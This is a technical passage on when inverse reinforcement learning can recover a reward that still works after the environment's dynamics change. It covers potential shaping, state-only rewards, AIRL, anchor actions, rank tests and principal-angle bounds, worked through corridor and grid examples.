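$$R'(s,a)=\big[R(s,a)+v(s)-\gamma v(s_{\text{new}})\big]+\gamma\big[v(s_{\text{new}})-v(s_{\text{old}})\big].$$

The first bracket is the true reward with potential shaping under the new dynamics, and this shaping does not affect behaviour. A planner using the learned reward therefore acts as if its reward were the true reward plus $\gamma[v(s_{\text{new}})-v(s_{\text{old}})]$. The extra term is zero wherever the transition has not changed.

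In the closed corridor, the extra term is 9 for pushing left in cell 2 and −9 for pushing right in cell 1. With this term added to the true reward, pushing left from cell 2 is worth 90 and going right is worth 9. The difference is 81, the same as between 100 and 19.

A new wall always changes two transitions, one on each side. If $v$ is higher by $d$ on one side, the planner gets a bonus of $\gamma d$ each time it pushes against the wall from that side and an equal penalty each time it pushes from the other. At a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever from the higher side adds $9d$ to the return. The corridor planner therefore makes the mistake whenever $v$ is higher in cell 2 than in cell 1 by more than 1. If $v$ is higher in cell 1, the bonus is harmless, because an agent in cell 1 can no longer reach the reward.

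Removing a wall also changes two transitions, but the planner can gain less from them. It gains $0.9d$ by going through the gap in one direction and loses $0.9d$ by coming back, so in a corridor it gains at most $0.9d$. In a larger grid it may return by another route and go through the gap again. The shortest such loop takes four moves, and repeating it forever adds $0.9d/(1-0.9^4)\approx2.6d$.

### Why the ambiguity can look harmless

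While the dynamics stay the same, the ambiguity left by a soft-optimal agent hardly matters in practice. All the feasible rewards differ only by potential shaping, so they rank policies in the same way, and the observer can plan in the open corridor without knowing whether $v$ in cell 2 is 0 or 1,000. After the passage closes, the choice between 0 and 1,000 decides where the agent goes.

The problem is worse if the reward can also depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024) use this wider form in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and argue that it reveals structure that Cao and colleagues miss. In the open corridor, going left from cell 2 always leads to cell 1, so the reward for going left from cell 2 and staying there never affects anything. An observer could set it to 1,000 or −1,000 and still fit the data perfectly. Once the passage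 closes, it is the only reward that matters for that action. Even an observer who knew that $v$ was zero everywhere could therefore be wrong about this reward by any amount.

The same is true of random dynamics. Suppose an action used to lead to each of two cells with probability 0.5, and now leads to the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching the first cell and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the second leaves the action's old average reward unchanged but raises the new one by 200. Other amounts can give the action any average reward under the new dynamics. This works for any change in the probabilities, however small, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

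Skalse and Abate used this same freedom to show that a slightly wrong model of the dynamics can ruin the inferred reward. The calculation is the same whether the observer misunderstood the old grid or someone changed it afterwards. Without a further assumption about the reward, fitting the original behaviour therefore gives no general guarantee for a grid with different transitions.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

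Fu and colleagues propose restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state. They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in some class. They prove that if the true reward is state-only and the environment meets a condition they call decomposability, then any state-only reward that explains a soft-optimal agent's behavior is disentangled for all dynamics.

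Shaping adds $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ to the reward, so the result can depend on the state alone only if $v(s')$ is the same for every action in $s$. In the corridor, the agent can move from cell 1 to cell 2 or stay, so $v$ must be equal in cells 1 and 2. From cell 2 it can move to cell 1 or cell 3, so $v$ must be equal in those cells too. Hence $v$ is constant, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. That constant is the same on every transition, whichever walls move, so after the passage closes the planner goes right from cell 2.

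Cao and colleagues define the decomposability condition precisely. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The environment is reward-decomposable if all its states are linked. For deterministic dynamics and a soft-optimal agent with an infinite horizon, they prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this condition holds.

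The corridor and the 5 by 5 grid both meet the condition. In the interior of the 5 by 5 grid, only cells of the same chessboard colour are linked, but an agent next to an outer wall can either stay put or step to a cell of the other colour, which links the two colours. On the chessboard grid without waiting, the agent never has such a choice, so white cells are never linked to black ones. Adding 9 to the white cells and subtracting 10 from the black ones still goes undetected there, because this change is itself state-only.

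Cycles of different lengths are not enough, as the earlier example with three states shows. The agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The links join B and C but leave A out. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward at A, −10 at B and −1 at C has no effect on behaviour. Going from A to B and back adds $9-9=0$ in discounted reward, and going from A through C and B adds $9-0.9-8.1=0$. Observing an agent with a suitable deadline would reveal this change, but observing one with an infinite future would not.

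The observer also has to collect the data in a suitable grid. If the passage in the corridor is closed during the recordings, an agent in cell 1 can't leave by either of its two actions, so it chooses evenly between them whatever the cell's reward is. The observer may then believe that this reward is 5. If the passage opens later, moving from cell 2 to cell 1 and staying there appears to return 45, and the planner gives up a true return of 9 to do it.

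For random dynamics, the general condition of Cao and colleagues compares the averages of $v$ over the possible next states. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only $v$ for which, in each state, all actions give the same average. Links alone do not guarantee this. For example, if the agent has just one action, which moves it to a random state, all states are linked but there are no choices to observe. But links are sufficient if the agent has enough actions with independent effects. Cao and colleagues criticise the original condition for leaving the role of the actions unclear.

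*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that decomposability can hold while the method of Fu and colleagues fails. It instead proposes the condition that $P-I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the transition matrix and $I$ the identity matrix. A random walk on the four-cell chessboard meets this condition, with rank 3, but its reward is not identifiable. The condition therefore cannot safely replace links in a deterministic grid.

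### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, for problems too large to list every state. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one model generates imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. In AIRL, the imitations are trajectories from a policy that is still learning. For each recorded step, the discriminator estimates the probability that it came from the original agent:

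$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current learned policy. The algorithm repeats three steps:

- Run the current policy to generate new trajectories.
- Adjust $f$ so that the discriminator separates these trajectories from the recorded ones more accurately.
- Improve the policy, using $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as its reward.

The reward in the last step equals $f-\log\pi$, so the policy maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1. When the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can do no better than chance and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Then $e^f=\pi$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the agent's policy.

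If $f$ can be any function of the state and action, the algorithm reaches this result. In the corridor, the learned reward is the last column of the earlier table. A soft-optimal planner using this reward will reproduce the old action probabilities in any grid with the same states and actions, because a future value of zero everywhere solves the planner's equations regardless of where the actions lead. In the rewired corridor, where "right" moves the agent left, such a planner gets a true return of only about 0.4 from cell 1, while one using the true reward would get about 5.6, not counting entropy bonuses.

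AIRL avoids this by splitting $f$ into two functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The observer keeps the state-only reward $g$, and $h$ absorbs the shaping. In the corridor, the perfect solution has $g$ equal to 0, 0 and 1, and $h$ equal to the soft values 11.12, 11.91 and 13.05. The solution stays perfect if the observer adds a constant to $g$ and ten times that constant to $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state.

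The AIRL paper first tests the method on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. Every action in state 0 has a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the agent always starts in state 1. The paper compares a state-only reward with one that can also depend on the action, and reports that AIRL can recover the true reward in these small problems. Random transitions make this a relatively easy test of identifiability. Comparing one action with each of the other three in each state gives 48 equations for the 16 values of $v$. If the transition probabilities are drawn independently, these equations almost always force $v$ to be constant.

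In 2017, Fu and colleagues also learned rewards for simulated control tasks in one environment and used them to train policies in another with very different dynamics. They report that state-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in the new environment, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. This result depends on training getting close to the perfect solution, which did not happen in econirl's simulation.

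### When the true reward depends on actions

An agent may care about what it does as well as where it is. For example, a robot uses more energy when it accelerates, and a treatment can have side effects whether or not the patient recovers. Fu and colleagues state a converse theorem, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. This can hold only if the true reward is also state-only, because a true reward that depends on actions is disentangled with respect to itself. If the true reward does depend on actions, restricting the search to state-only rewards would exclude it.

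The recordings can sometimes reveal that the restriction is wrong. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a soft-optimal policy only if there are numbers $v$ that satisfy

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\big[v(s_a)-v(s_b)\big]$$

for every state and every pair of actions, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the next states. In the corridor, the log odds of going right are 0.71, 1.74 and 1.03 in cells 1, 2 and 3. These give the differences in $v$ between cells 1 and 2, cells 1 and 3, and cells 2 and 3. The first and third must therefore add up to the second, and they do.

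Suppose that every push to the right also costs the agent 0.6. Apart from its effect on future values, the cost lowers each of the three log odds by 0.6. The sum of the first and third then falls short of the second by 0.6, so the observer can tell that no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the $v$ that best fits the equations by least squares, then using it to calculate a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. The resulting reward makes going right cost 0.2 more than going left in cells 1 and 3, but 0.2 less in cell 2. The method keeps the reward's dependence on actions small, but it doesn't necessarily find the agent's actual costs.

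Other action-dependent rewards pass the test. Suppose the alternative reward is the agent's true reward. From the agent's behaviour in the open corridor, the observer recovers state-only rewards of 0, 0 and 1, up to a constant. After the passage closes, the observer sends the agent right, which gives a return of 19 under the true reward, whereas pushing against the wall would have given 100. The state-only assumption, which avoided the first mistake, causes the opposite mistake here, and the observer could not have detected this from the original recordings.

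### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often deal with the missing information by assuming that they know the reward of one action. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a general version of this approach. They choose an anchor policy $\mu$ and require that its average immediate reward in each state equal a chosen number $g(s)$:

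$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,R'(s,a)=g(s).$$

In the simplest case, the anchor policy always takes the same action, such as doing nothing, and $g(s)$ is the reward for that action. John Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement sets the reward of a reference action to zero. Specifying the reward for one action provides one number per state, exactly as many as a soft-optimal policy leaves undetermined. The other rewards can still depend on the action.

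The anchor condition implies that $v(s)$ is the discounted sum of the errors in $g$ that the agent would meet if it started in $s$ and followed the anchor policy. If $g$ is correct, $v$ is zero everywhere and the recovered reward is the true one. If $g$ is wrong by the same constant in every state, $v$ is also constant, which does no harm when the dynamics change. For any other error, the observer can put $v$ into the rule for changed transitions to find the error's effect.

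For example, an observer might assume that going left in the corridor always has a reward of 0. This is false in cell 3, where either action has a reward of 1. The resulting $v$ is 0, 0 and −1, and going right has anchored rewards of 0, 0.9 and 0.9 in the three cells. This reward fits the original policy, and it still works after the passage between cells 1 and 2 is closed, because $v$ is the same on both sides. But in the rewired corridor, a planner that optimizes this reward from cell 1 moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 to collect the supposed 0.9 for pressing "right" in cell 2. Its true return is 0 instead of 8.1. If the observer had correctly set the reward for going left to 0, 0 and 1, they would have recovered the true reward.

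Hao and colleagues mention one way to base $g$ on evidence in medicine. If historical records show the outcomes of standard care for patients in each state, the observer can use standard care as the anchor policy and the average outcome as $g$. This requires that the recorded outcomes measure the same reward the expert was pursuing and that the records come from patients treated under the anchor policy.

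### Estimating the reward and the new plan together

Once the observer has chosen an anchor, there is still the problem of limited data. Hao and colleagues call the original environment the source and the new one the target, and write one set of equations for each. For a single anchor action $a_0$, the source equations are

$$q_1(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma_1\mathbb E[q_1(s',a_0)],$$

and the reward is $q_1(s,a)-q_1(s,a_0)+g(s)$. The target equations are those of a soft-optimal planner that uses this reward with the new dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

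The obvious method solves the source equations first and then treats the estimated reward as known. Any error in that solution passes directly into the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve both sets of equations in one optimisation, so that the source solution can still adjust. They prove that this removes the main effect of an imperfect source solution and leaves only terms that shrink faster than the error. Errors in the estimated dynamics still affect both methods. With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, but the joint method is not guaranteed to be better in every finite sample, because it solves a larger problem.

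The comparison used a simulator of sepsis treatment, simplified to 128 patient states. The 8 actions were the possible combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the anchor action was giving no treatment. The target dynamics differed only slightly from the source. For each state and action, an average of 1.5% of the probability, and at most 2.6%, moved to other next states. The discount factor rose from 0.95 to 0.975. The target data had 25,000 episodes of 20 steps, while the source data varied from 2,500 to 12,500 episodes. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

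A third method started from the separate solution and corrected it jointly. These are the results with 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. Regret is the loss in return compared with the best policy for the anchored reward, and the other columns are mean squared errors.

| Method | Regret | Action values | State values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
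| Joint | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.74 | 4.76 |
| Joint correction of the separate solution | 0.168 | 3.26 | 6.42 | 18.6 |

The joint method estimated the state values far more accurately, but its policy was hardly better. Regret fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570 at a temperature of 0.2, and from 0.0554 to 0.0546 at 0.4. Almost all the error in the state values came from misjudging the value of the chosen actions rather than from choosing different ones. A planner can overestimate every action in a state by the same amount and still choose correctly. The joint method therefore matters most to someone who needs to predict the return, for instance to decide whether a new treatment policy is worth adopting.

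The third method reached almost the same regret with a much larger reward error. Hao and colleagues attribute the larger error to poor estimates for the no-treatment action. Every recovered reward is a comparison with that action, so a mistake in its estimate affects the rewards of all other actions in the same state. An anchor action should therefore have a known reward and appear often enough in the recordings for the observer to estimate it well. The joint methods also kept their advantage in the target when Hao and colleagues repeated the test with a larger change in the dynamics, averaging 8.8%.

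All these scores are computed as if the anchored reward were the true reward. The simulator's own reward is 1 when the patient is well enough to leave, −1 when at least two vital measurements are abnormal, and 0 otherwise. Hao and colleagues used it to construct the expert and to set the reward for no treatment. The anchored reward would therefore match the simulator's average reward in the source if the recovery step used the expert's discount factor and temperature. Even then, it would not match exactly in the target, because the simulator's reward depends on the patient's next state, so its average changes with the dynamics. For any state and action, this average changes by at most about 0.05 in the main test and 0.31 in the test with the larger change.

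## The same agent observed under two dynamics or two discount factors

An observer who cannot assume a state-only reward, and does not know the reward of any action, can watch the same soft-optimal agent in a second grid or with a second discount factor. The same reward must then explain both policies, which in many cases is enough to identify it up to an added constant.

### What the second policy adds

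The alternative reward for the corridor, which adds 10 in cell 2 and subtracts 9 for moving there, produces the same policy as the true reward only at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, the 10 arrives one step later and is discounted to 5, so the net effect of each move into cell 2 is −4. At a temperature of 1, an agent then goes right from cell 1 with probability 0.54 under the true reward and 0.03 under the alternative. An observer who sees the agent at both discount factors can therefore rule out the alternative.

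For the general case, apply Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues to each policy and set the two expressions for the reward equal:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[v_1(s')]=\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[v_2(s')].$$

Here $\mathbb E_1$ and $\mathbb E_2$ are averages over the next state under the first and second dynamics. The observer knows everything except the values $v_1$ and $v_2$. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. The corridor has 6 equations in 6 unknowns. The 5 by 5 grid has 100 equations in 50 unknowns if the goal counts as an ordinary cell.

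Having enough equations does not settle the matter, because some of them may repeat what the others already imply. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision processes value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[w(s')]=\tilde w(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[\tilde w(s')]\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Their Theorem 2 says that if the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies either determine the reward up to a constant or have no reward in common.

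To see why, suppose that two different pairs of value functions solve the first set of equations. Subtracting one solution from the other cancels the policies, so the differences $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy the second equation. One of them must therefore be constant, which makes the other constant too, and the two rewards differ by a constant. If the equations contradict each other, no single reward explains both policies. In the 5 by 5 grid, at most 49 of the 100 equations can be independent, so at least 51 can be used to check the assumption that the agent had the same reward both times.

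The corridor and the rewired corridor, in which "left" and "right" change places, are value-distinguishing. Closing the passage between cells 1 and 2 instead gives a pair that is not value-distinguishing, because only the moves between those two cells change, so any $w$ with equal values in cells 1 and 2 satisfies the equation with $\tilde w=w$. From this pair, the observer learns how $v$ differs between cells 1 and 2 but nothing about cell 3.

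The same reasoning gives a minimum for larger grids. Each passage that is open in one layout and closed in the other links the values of the two cells it joins, and these links must connect all the cells. Connecting the 25 cells of a 5 by 5 grid takes at least 24 links, so a second layout with the same discount factor must differ from the first in at least 24 of the grid's 40 passages for the reward to be identifiable.

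### The rank test

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly because it refers to all possible functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The observer stacks one block of rows for each action:

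$$A=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. Full rank, $2|S|$, is impossible because adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy. For the corridor, the required rank is 5. The original and rewired corridors together give rank 5, while the open and closed corridors together give only 4. Each further environment adds another column of blocks and raises the required rank by $|S|$.

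If the two conditions differ only in the discount factor, the test simplifies to whether the differences $T_{a_1}-T_{a_j}$, stacked for all the other actions $a_j$, have rank $|S|-1$. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. In a deterministic grid, it means all cells must be linked in the sense of the previous section, as they are in the corridor. An experimenter usually cannot set an agent's discount factor directly but can change the effective discount factor by ending episodes at random. If every move has a 10% chance of ending the episode, an agent that knows this and discounts by 0.9 behaves as if it discounted by 0.81.

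Once the test succeeds, the observer solves the equations for the values by least squares and puts them into Theorem 1 to obtain the reward. (The printed algorithm reverses the signs of the value terms in this last step. It also inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the rank is $2|S|-1$, so a user needs a pseudo-inverse.)

In practice the observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities, and tiny errors can turn a matrix that fails the test into one that passes. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass whenever this singular value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. With four actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, the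 threshold is about $2.5\epsilon$.

### Random environments and a noisy grid

The first experiment used randomly generated transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, which give 90 equations in 36 unknowns. In all 100 random draws, the rank was 35, the target, and the recovered reward differed from the true one only by a constant. Random environments are an easy case because nothing in them makes the equations repeat each other.

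The second experiment used a 10 by 10 grid with four moves. With probability $1-\alpha$ the agent's move had its intended effect, and with probability $\alpha$ the agent went to a neighbouring cell chosen at random. If the intended move would have taken the agent off the grid, it stayed where it was. Part of the reward depended on the cell. The other part, which a state-only method would have missed, depended on the move: −30 for right, −20 for down, −10 for left and 0 for up.

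Rolland and colleagues first compared an agent at $\alpha=0.4$ with one at $\alpha=0.2$, both with a discount factor of 0.9. They then kept $\alpha$ fixed and changed the discount factor. The rank condition held both times, and they recovered all 400 rewards up to a constant. Their algorithm takes the two policies as given, so the experiment checks the algebra but not how well the method works when the policies are estimated from limited recordings.

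Neither noise level was zero, so the comparison of noise levels does not cover a fully deterministic grid. A calculation from the value-distinguishing equation fills the gap. Subtract the equations for two actions in the same cell. The random part of the move is the same for both actions and drops out, so $(1-\alpha_1)w-(1-\alpha_2)\tilde w$ must be equal in the two cells to which the actions would lead. Because all the cells in this grid are linked, this combination is constant everywhere. Substituting it back gives

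$$w(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_U[w(s')]+\text{constant},$$

where $\mathbb E_U$ is the average over the neighbours of $s$. Averaging and discounting both shrink the differences between cells, so only a constant $w$ can satisfy this. Any two different noise levels below 1 therefore identify the reward, and one of them can be 0. If both are 0 and the discount factor is the same, the second observation only repeats the first. Two discount factors are enough in the deterministic grid, again because its cells are linked.

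These results depend on the outer walls. The noise always moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, so the agent can stay on the same chessboard colour only by pushing against a wall. Without the walls, every step would change the colour of the agent's cell.

### The chessboard under two conditions

On the chessboard, where every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, a second condition of the same kind does not help. This too is a calculation from the value-distinguishing equation. Let $w$ be $p$ on white cells and $q$ on black cells, and let $\tilde w$ be $\tilde p$ on white and $\tilde q$ on black. Since the next cell always has the other colour, the equation reduces to

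$$p-\gamma_1q=\tilde p-\gamma_2\tilde q,\qquad q-\gamma_1p=\tilde q-\gamma_2\tilde p.$$

For any $p$ and $q$, these two equations have a solution for $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$, because their determinant, $1-\gamma_2^2$, is positive. The observer can choose $p\ne q$, so the pair is never value-distinguishing.

For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, take $p=0$ and $q=-10$. The solution is $\tilde p\approx5.33$ and $\tilde q\approx-7.33$, and both sides of the equations equal 9 on white cells and −10 on black cells. This is the addition from the earlier chessboard example, and it stays undetected at the second discount factor. On the four-cell board the matrix has rank 6, one short of the required 7.

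The derivation does not depend on which neighbour the agent steps to, so two wall layouts fail in the same way as long as a blocked move sends the agent to another neighbour instead of leaving it in place. Adding more layouts of this kind does not help. If the agent could stand still in even one cell of the four-cell board in one of the two conditions, its behaviour there would reveal the addition.

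Rolland and colleagues prove a more general negative result. They call a part of the state exogenous if its next value depends only on its own present value, and not on the agent's action or the rest of the state. Examples include the weather, customer demand and stock prices. If the state has an exogenous part, an observer cannot identify the reward from any number of agents, even if that part changes differently for each agent. The observer could add a bonus of 5 to every action on rainy days. The agent cannot make rain more or less likely, so the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy. On the chessboard, the colour of the agent's cell is exogenous.

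### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

An observer who only wants to plan for one particular new grid may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the agents in the first two gives a soft-optimal policy for the true reward in the third. They prove that this happens exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}(A_{12})=\operatorname{rank}(A_{123})-|S|,$$

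where $A_{12}$ is the matrix for the first two environments and $A_{123}$ the matrix for all three. In other words, watching the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

For example, in the corridor with its first passage open and then closed, the two policies together force $v$ to be equal in cells 1 and 2 but leave $v$ in cell 3 free. The observer can therefore plan for a corridor where a one-way door lets the agent go from cell 1 to cell 2 but not back. The same data are insufficient for a corridor with a wall between cells 2 and 3, because $v$ can differ across that wall.

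An observer who sees the agent act under two discount factors in one environment can predict its behaviour at any other discount factor, without knowing the reward, if at least one action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if the agent ends up in the same state whichever it takes first. This holds on the four-cell chessboard, where changing column and then row leads to the same cell as changing row and then column. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two non-commuting actions in which the prediction fails.

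Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a version of the 10 by 10 grid with wind. The state includes one of four wind directions, which makes 400 states, and the wind pushes the agent one extra step. A new direction is drawn at random at each step, whatever the agent does, so the reward is not identifiable. Adding agents, each with a different distribution of wind directions, reduced the ambiguity until there were four, after which more agents made no difference. The reward recovered from four agents gave the correct policy under a new distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four reflects the four wind directions, but they do not prove it.

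A second test used an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and productivity, with 20 levels of each, and productivity changes at random regardless of investment. With two environments that differed in the size of the productivity shocks (0.02 and 0.04), the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification. The condition for generalising to a third environment with shocks of 0.6 still held.

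When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the test for rewards of this form reached its maximum rank of 803. The two policies therefore determined the weights exactly, with no unknown constant. Knowing the form of the reward resolved an ambiguity that more observations could not, as it had in the earlier grid with two landmarks.

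### A wrong reward that fits two agents almost perfectly

The rank test is pass-or-fail, but a pair of environments can pass by a very small margin. Cao and colleagues warned that errors in the estimated policies matter much more if the second-smallest singular value of the linear system is tiny compared with the largest. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how serious the consequences can be with an example small enough to check by hand.

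The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Suppose the observer learns the negative of this reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore chooses evenly between its actions under either reward, so the wrong reward fits its behavior perfectly.

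In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, an agent with the true reward takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.4978, and one with the opposite reward does so with probability 0.5022. Under the opposite reward, the behaviour of the agent with the true reward falls short of the best possible return by only about 0.0001. Yet the two environments pass the rank test for every $\beta$ above zero.

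An observer who knew the exact policies would notice the difference between 0.4978 and 0.5022 and reject the wrong reward. Doing this from recordings takes a great deal of data. After 50,000 visits to state 0, the standard error of the estimated probability is still about 0.0022, as large as the deviation from one half that distinguishes the two rewards.

In a third environment, the agent can never leave state 1. In state 0, action 0 keeps it there and action 1 takes it to state 1. A soft-optimal planner with the wrong reward avoids state 1, staying in state 0 with probability 0.96 at each step. Starting from state 0, its true return is about 5.9 including entropy bonuses, when it could have been 15.5. Starting from state 1, it loses nothing because its actions make no difference there. The average loss over the two starting states is 4.81.

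Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report the same loss, but their printed formula describes a different third environment, in which only action 0 in state 1 leads to state 0. The loss there would be about 1.14, so the formula is probably a misprint. The figure of 4.81 is an ordinary discounted sum, whereas their formal definition of loss multiplies such sums by $1-\gamma$, which would make it 0.48. Neither point affects the argument, since the planner does badly in both versions.

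### Principal angles

The example has a geometric explanation. Treat each reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. Potential shaping under dynamics $P$ moves this point within a subspace

$$\mathcal U_P=\{\,v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_P[v(s')]\ :\ v \text{ any function of the state}\,\}.$$

The first agent's policy restricts the true reward to a flat surface parallel to $\mathcal U_{P^0}$, and the second agent's policy restricts it to one parallel to $\mathcal U_{P^1}$. The rank test checks whether the two subspaces share any direction other than the one that adds a constant to the reward. If they do not, the surfaces meet only in rewards that differ by a constant. But if the surfaces are nearly parallel, a slight shift in one of them moves the intersection a long way.

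Principal angles measure how nearly parallel two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on. For shaping subspaces, the first angle is always 0 because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is above 0 exactly when the environments pass the rank test. If the columns of matrices A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

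Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the second angle, $\theta_2$, to bound the loss in a new environment. If both agents are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then a planner with this reward loses at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under any dynamics whatsoever. The constant $\eta$ describes how strongly the entropy bonus holds the policy in place when the reward changes, and $\sigma$ describes how visibly behaviour responds to the reward.

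The proof has three steps. First, if an agent is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward lies within a distance $\bar\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of the agent's surface. Second, two strips of this half-width that cross at an angle $\theta_2$ overlap in a diamond whose farthest corner is $\bar\varepsilon/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the centre, so the learned reward is at most that far from the true one, apart from a constant. Third, the loss in any environment is at most the square of this distance divided by $2\eta$.

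The table gives the second angle, $\theta_2$, for several pairs of conditions, and the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ by which it multiplies the bound. These values are calculated from the definition and are not published figures. The theorem assumes a common discount factor, but the angle can be computed the same way when the discount factors differ.

| Pair of conditions | Second angle | Factor |
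|---|---|---|
| Corridor and rewired corridor | 57° | 4.5 |
| Corridor with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5 | 9.2° | 160 |
| Corridor with discount factors 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.9° | 3,500 |
| Two-state example with $\beta=0.01$ | 0.37° | 98,000 |
| Corridor with one passage open, then closed | 0° | no bound |

Changing what the moves do is much more informative here than changing the discount factor. Two similar discount factors pass the rank test, but the resulting factor is almost 800 times as large as the one for the rewired corridor.

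The other constants make the guarantee weaker still. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor

$$|A|^{2+H}\exp(2RH/\lambda),\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With two actions, $R=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this comes to about 2 trillion. A lower temperature increases it further. A different bonus, based on the Tsallis entropy, replaces the exponential with a polynomial. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

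They also prove a result for an observer who has seen only one environment. The loss in a new environment is then at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and $D$ is the greatest distance between two rewards that the observer considers possible. The learned reward is thus safe to use after a sufficiently small change in the transition probabilities, provided that $D$ is not too large. Moving a wall is not a small change in this sense. Closing one passage in the corridor gives a largest angle of about 48°, so the bound allows a large loss, in keeping with the planner that pushed against the new wall forever.

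### Two winds on a 6 by 6 grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour look for a reward that fits several agents at once by minimising the sum of the agents' shortfalls from optimal behaviour. Their algorithm computes a policy for the current reward in each environment, generates trajectories from it, and compares them with the recordings. It then raises the reward of state-action pairs that the real agents visit more often than the generated trajectories do, and lowers the reward of those they visit less often. For $K$ agents, the number of recordings needed from each is of order $K/\hat\varepsilon^2$. With two agents, 36 cells and 4 actions, the constants in the proof require about 25 million recordings from each agent to guarantee $\hat\varepsilon=0.01$ with 95% probability.

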